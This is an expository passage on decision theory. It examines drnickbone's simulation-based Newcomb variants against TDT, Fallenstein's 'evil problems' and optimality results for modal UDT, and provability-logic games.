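If CDT players take both boxes and TDT players take only B, the box is empty after heads and full after tails. Their average winnings are:

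TDT: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

CDT: 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,001,000 = $501,000

CDT players therefore win $1,000 more than TDT players, although Omega is equally likely to simulate either theory. TDT players would not gain by also taking both boxes, because box B would then always be empty and everyone would get $1,000. The table shows the average winnings of one theory's followers for each combination of the two theories' choices.

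| | The other theory's followers take only B | The other theory's followers take both |
|---|---|---|
| This theory's followers take only B | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| This theory's followers take both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

Members of either group earn $499,000 more on average if their group takes only box B, whatever the other group does. One reader concluded that CDT makes a mistake here but happens to lose less from it than TDT does. The figures support this conclusion. By taking both boxes, CDT players cost themselves $499,000 each on average and cost TDT players $500,000 each, so the CDT players end up $1,000 ahead.

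CDT players might not make this mistake. A CDT player who hears about the coin has to consider that she may be the simulated player. If she cares about what the real player wins, she has the same reason to take only box B as a CDT player who might be an exact copy. Both groups would then get $1,000,000.

In a more general version, Omega never mentions TDT and picks the simulated player at random from a large collection of programs. Let q be the share of those programs that run the real player's computation. If q is above 0.001, she should take only box B, as with the gating variable in Newcomb's problem.

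Suppose 80% of the programs share one computation and take only box B. The rest take both boxes and are of many different kinds, each making up less than 0.1% of the collection. The majority average $800,000 and the others $801,000. A TDT agent of a rare kind would also take both boxes, so the extra $1,000 goes to players whose computation is rare, whichever theory they follow. Small groups that defected against a cooperative majority in the prisoner's dilemma had the same advantage.

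### Telling yourself apart from the simulation

A TDT player could win the extra $1,000 if she knew she was not the simulated agent. One of drnickbone's readers imagined "TDT-prime", a program that differs from TDT only in some way that shouldn't matter. A player running TDT-prime would know that Omega had simulated a different program, so she would take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

Another reader worked this out with two programs, Alice and Bob, which are identical except for a comment that gives the program's name. Each can read its own code. Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. When Alice plays, she finds that the simulated code matches hers, so she takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. When Bob plays, he notices the different name. He knows that Alice will have taken only box B and that his choice has no bearing on hers, so he takes both boxes.

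The name in the comment works like the colour of the walls in Yudkowsky's story about Andy. Omega has told Bob the name of the program it simulated, so Bob is like an Andy who knows that only the real room is green.

Programs that can tell themselves apart so easily might stop cooperating. If Bob can treat Alice as a different agent because of one comment, each might also defect against the other in a prisoner's dilemma for the same reason. drnickbone feared that TDT agents would become "CliqueBots", which cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

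The reader who invented Alice and Bob thought the two could avoid this. In the prisoner's dilemma, each faces a program identical to itself apart from the name. If both summarise the situation as "the other player is the same as me except for a comment", they have the same input, produce the same output, and cooperate. In Omega's game their inputs differ, because Alice is told that Omega simulated her own code and Bob is told that it simulated somebody else's.

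Someone objected that Bob sees the same code in both games but calls it his own in one and another agent's in the other. The reply was that Bob always regards Alice's code as equivalent to his, but Alice's situation differs between the games. In Omega's game, Bob is thinking about Alice thinking about a copy of Alice, while in the prisoner's dilemma he is thinking about Alice thinking about Bob. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on both programs choosing the right summary. TDT includes no method for choosing it, and its defenders haven't provided one.

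*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, gives better evidence that programs need not be CliqueBots. It shows that FairBot, described earlier, can cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own. But FairBot only has to prove what its opponent will do, while Bob also has to decide when a small difference justifies acting differently.

Even if Bob succeeds, Alice earns $1,000 less than he does. Omega can simulate any exact version of TDT, and every other version will then do better than the simulated one. If Omega instead says only that the simulated player used some form of TDT, Bob can't rule out that it was him, so he takes only box B.

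drnickbone discussed tricks of this kind in a follow-up post, *Sneaky Strategies for TDT*. A similar idea for the game with ten boxes is to divide TDT agents into two types by adding a random bit to each one's code. Type A always takes box 1 and type B always takes box 2.

- If Omega simulates type A, the money goes into box 2, and a real player of type B finds it.
- If Omega simulates type B, the money goes into box 1, and a real player of type A finds it.

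If the two types are equally common, a TDT player wins half the time instead of one time in ten. A CDT player who doesn't know which type Omega simulated can't win more than half the time either. But the trick fails if Omega starts each simulation with a TDT agent that has not yet received its random bit. Over many simulations, boxes 1 and 2 each come up half the time, so Omega puts the money in box 3. Neither type ever chooses that box, and a CDT player who understands the arrangement always wins.

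A TDT agent could also differ from the simulation more drastically, by rewriting herself to follow CDT before the game begins. One reader thought the simulated agent would do the same, leaving the real one with only $1,000. That is right if the simulation starts early enough for the simulated agent to hear about the game and rewrite herself. But if Omega always simulates an agent who first hears of the game inside the room, the real agent can switch to CDT beforehand and collect $1,001,000. She would then have a reason to replace her theory, and Yudkowsky had designed TDT to avoid giving agents such a reason.

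### A problem to defeat every theory

The game with ten boxes can be set up against any decision theory, not just TDT. Omega can simulate the theory's followers and put the money where they are least likely to look, and an outsider who can work out what they do will always find it. CDT may do even worse in its own version than TDT does. To find the money, a causal agent would have to predict which box she was going to take, and one reader thought that her calculation would never end.

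Benja Fallenstein turned drnickbone's argument into a theorem about modal UDT. Like the other proof-based agents described earlier, modal UDT looks for proofs about the best outcomes first and acts on the first proof it finds. It is expressed in provability logic, a formal language for statements about what Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove. It needs a halting oracle to know when no proof exists.

Fallenstein also defined fairness formally. A problem is extensional if any two agents who perform the same act get the same outcome, whatever their source code. It is provably extensional if provability logic can prove this.

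For any theory T that can be written in this logic, Fallenstein constructs an "evil" problem:

1. Work out what T would do in this very problem.
2. If the player does the same thing, give her the second-best outcome.
3. If she does anything else, give her the best outcome.

The first step of the definition is to determine what T does in a problem that itself depends on what T does. Despite this apparent circularity, a theorem of provability logic guarantees that there is exactly one answer. The problem is also provably extensional, since the player's payoff depends only on her act.

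Suppose there are two buttons and T presses the red one. Pressing red then wins the smaller prize, while a trivial program that always presses green wins the larger one. The trivial program has its own evil problem, in which pressing green wins the smaller prize. So no theory of this kind, including modal UDT, gets the best available outcome in every fair problem.

A commenter objected that the rival beats T only by doing more calculation, since it has to work out what T does to know which button to press. If T were told the rival's choice, it could make the same one. But the commenter then noticed that telling the agent the rival's choice doesn't always help. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor fills box B only if a UDT agent would one-box *after* learning that a CDT agent takes both boxes. Even knowing the CDT agent's choice, the UDT agent has to one-box to get the million,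 and the CDT agent again gets $1,000 more.

### What modal UDT can achieve

In November 2014, a day after presenting the evil problems, Fallenstein published a more encouraging result. For every provably extensional problem, there is a true statement that, when added to PA's axioms, makes modal UDT do as well as any agent could.

1. In a provably extensional problem, each act leads to one definite outcome, so there is a true list of which act leads to which outcome.
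2. Add this list to the axioms. Modal UDT can now prove that the best act leads to the best available outcome.
3. Suppose that it first found a proof that some act led to an even better outcome. It would perform that act, and because its axioms are true, it would get that outcome. This is impossible, since no agent can get anything better than the best available.
4. The search therefore reaches the best available outcome and stops there, and the agent performs an act that leads to it.

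This is compatible with the evil problems because the extra axiom depends on the problem. With a stronger axiom, modal UDT is a different agent from the one the evil problem was built to defeat. It can prove what the weaker version will do and then act differently, as Bob does with Alice. But the stronger version has its own evil problem, which requires a still stronger axiom to solve.

Giving the agent a list of what every act leads to seems like giving it the answer, and Fallenstein's follow-up post, *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, shows that it needs less information. Modal UDT does at least as well as a rival theory if its axioms let it prove what the rival would do and what outcome the rival would get. It searches from the best outcome down, so if it finds nothing better before it reaches the rival's outcome, it settles for that one.

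Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that the agent can use an axiom from a standard series instead of a special one for each problem. The first axiom is that PA is consistent, the second is that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency, and each later axiom adds another layer in the same way. For any given provably extensional problem, an axiom far enough along the series is strong enough, but no single axiom is strong enough for all such problems.

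These results apply to games that run the player's program and respond to what it does. They don't extend to every game in which a predictor tries to *prove* what the player will do. Patrick LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, showed this with two games with the same two buttons. The player wins the first game if PA proves that she presses red, and the second if PA proves that she presses green. A program that always presses red wins the first game and one that always presses green wins the second, but no theory of this kind wins both.

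Such a theory can distinguish the two games only by what PA proves about them. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and the player would press the same button in both games. So a proof that she presses red in one and green in the other would also prove that PA is consistent, which PA can't do unless it is inconsistent. She may press the right button in both games, but in at least one of them the predictor won't be able to prove that she does.

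### Two ways to judge a loss

Whether drnickbone's games count against TDT depends partly on what we compare the agent with. *Third-person counterfactuals* points out that the optimality theorem is about whether *another agent* would have done better in the same problem, not whether *this agent* would have done better by choosing differently. The two questions have different answers in drnickbone's first game.

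| What we change | Result for a TDT player who took only B |
|---|---|
| A CDT player takes her place | $1,000 more |
| The TDT computation returns "both boxes" | $999,000 less |

Similarly, in an evil problem, another agent could get the best outcome, but an agent following the theory the problem targets gets the second-best outcome whatever it does. Judged only by what its own computation could have achieved, the agent makes no mistake in either game.

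A defender of TDT has to judge Newcomb's problem and drnickbone's games by the same comparison. When one-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, they are comparing different agents, and TDT loses drnickbone's games on that comparison. If she instead asks how each agent would have done if its own computation had returned something else, TDT does well in both Newcomb's problem and drnickbone's games. But a causal decision theorist has no reason to accept that comparison, because it assumes TDT's view of what an agent should imagine changing.

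The second comparison can also mislead an agent that relies on proofs. In another example from Fallenstein, pressing button B always gives a middling prize. Pressing button A gives the top prize, unless PA proves that the agent won't press A, in which case pressing it gives the worst prize. A program that always presses A gets the top prize, but modal UDT, using PA, presses B and gets the middling one.

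It does so because it can prove that pressing A would pay the worst prize. Suppose it had such a proof and pressed A anyway. It knows that pressing B pays the middling prize, so it would press A only if it had also proved that A pays at least as much as B. The two proofs would contradict each other unless it didn't press A, so together they would prove that it won't press A. In that case, A does pay the worst prize. By Löb's theorem, PA can therefore prove, without further assumptions, that pressing A pays the worst prize.

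Modal UDT has chosen correctly given what it can prove, since B is better than the worst prize. But PA never proves that the agent won't press A, so we would expect the agent to have received the top prize if it had pressed A.
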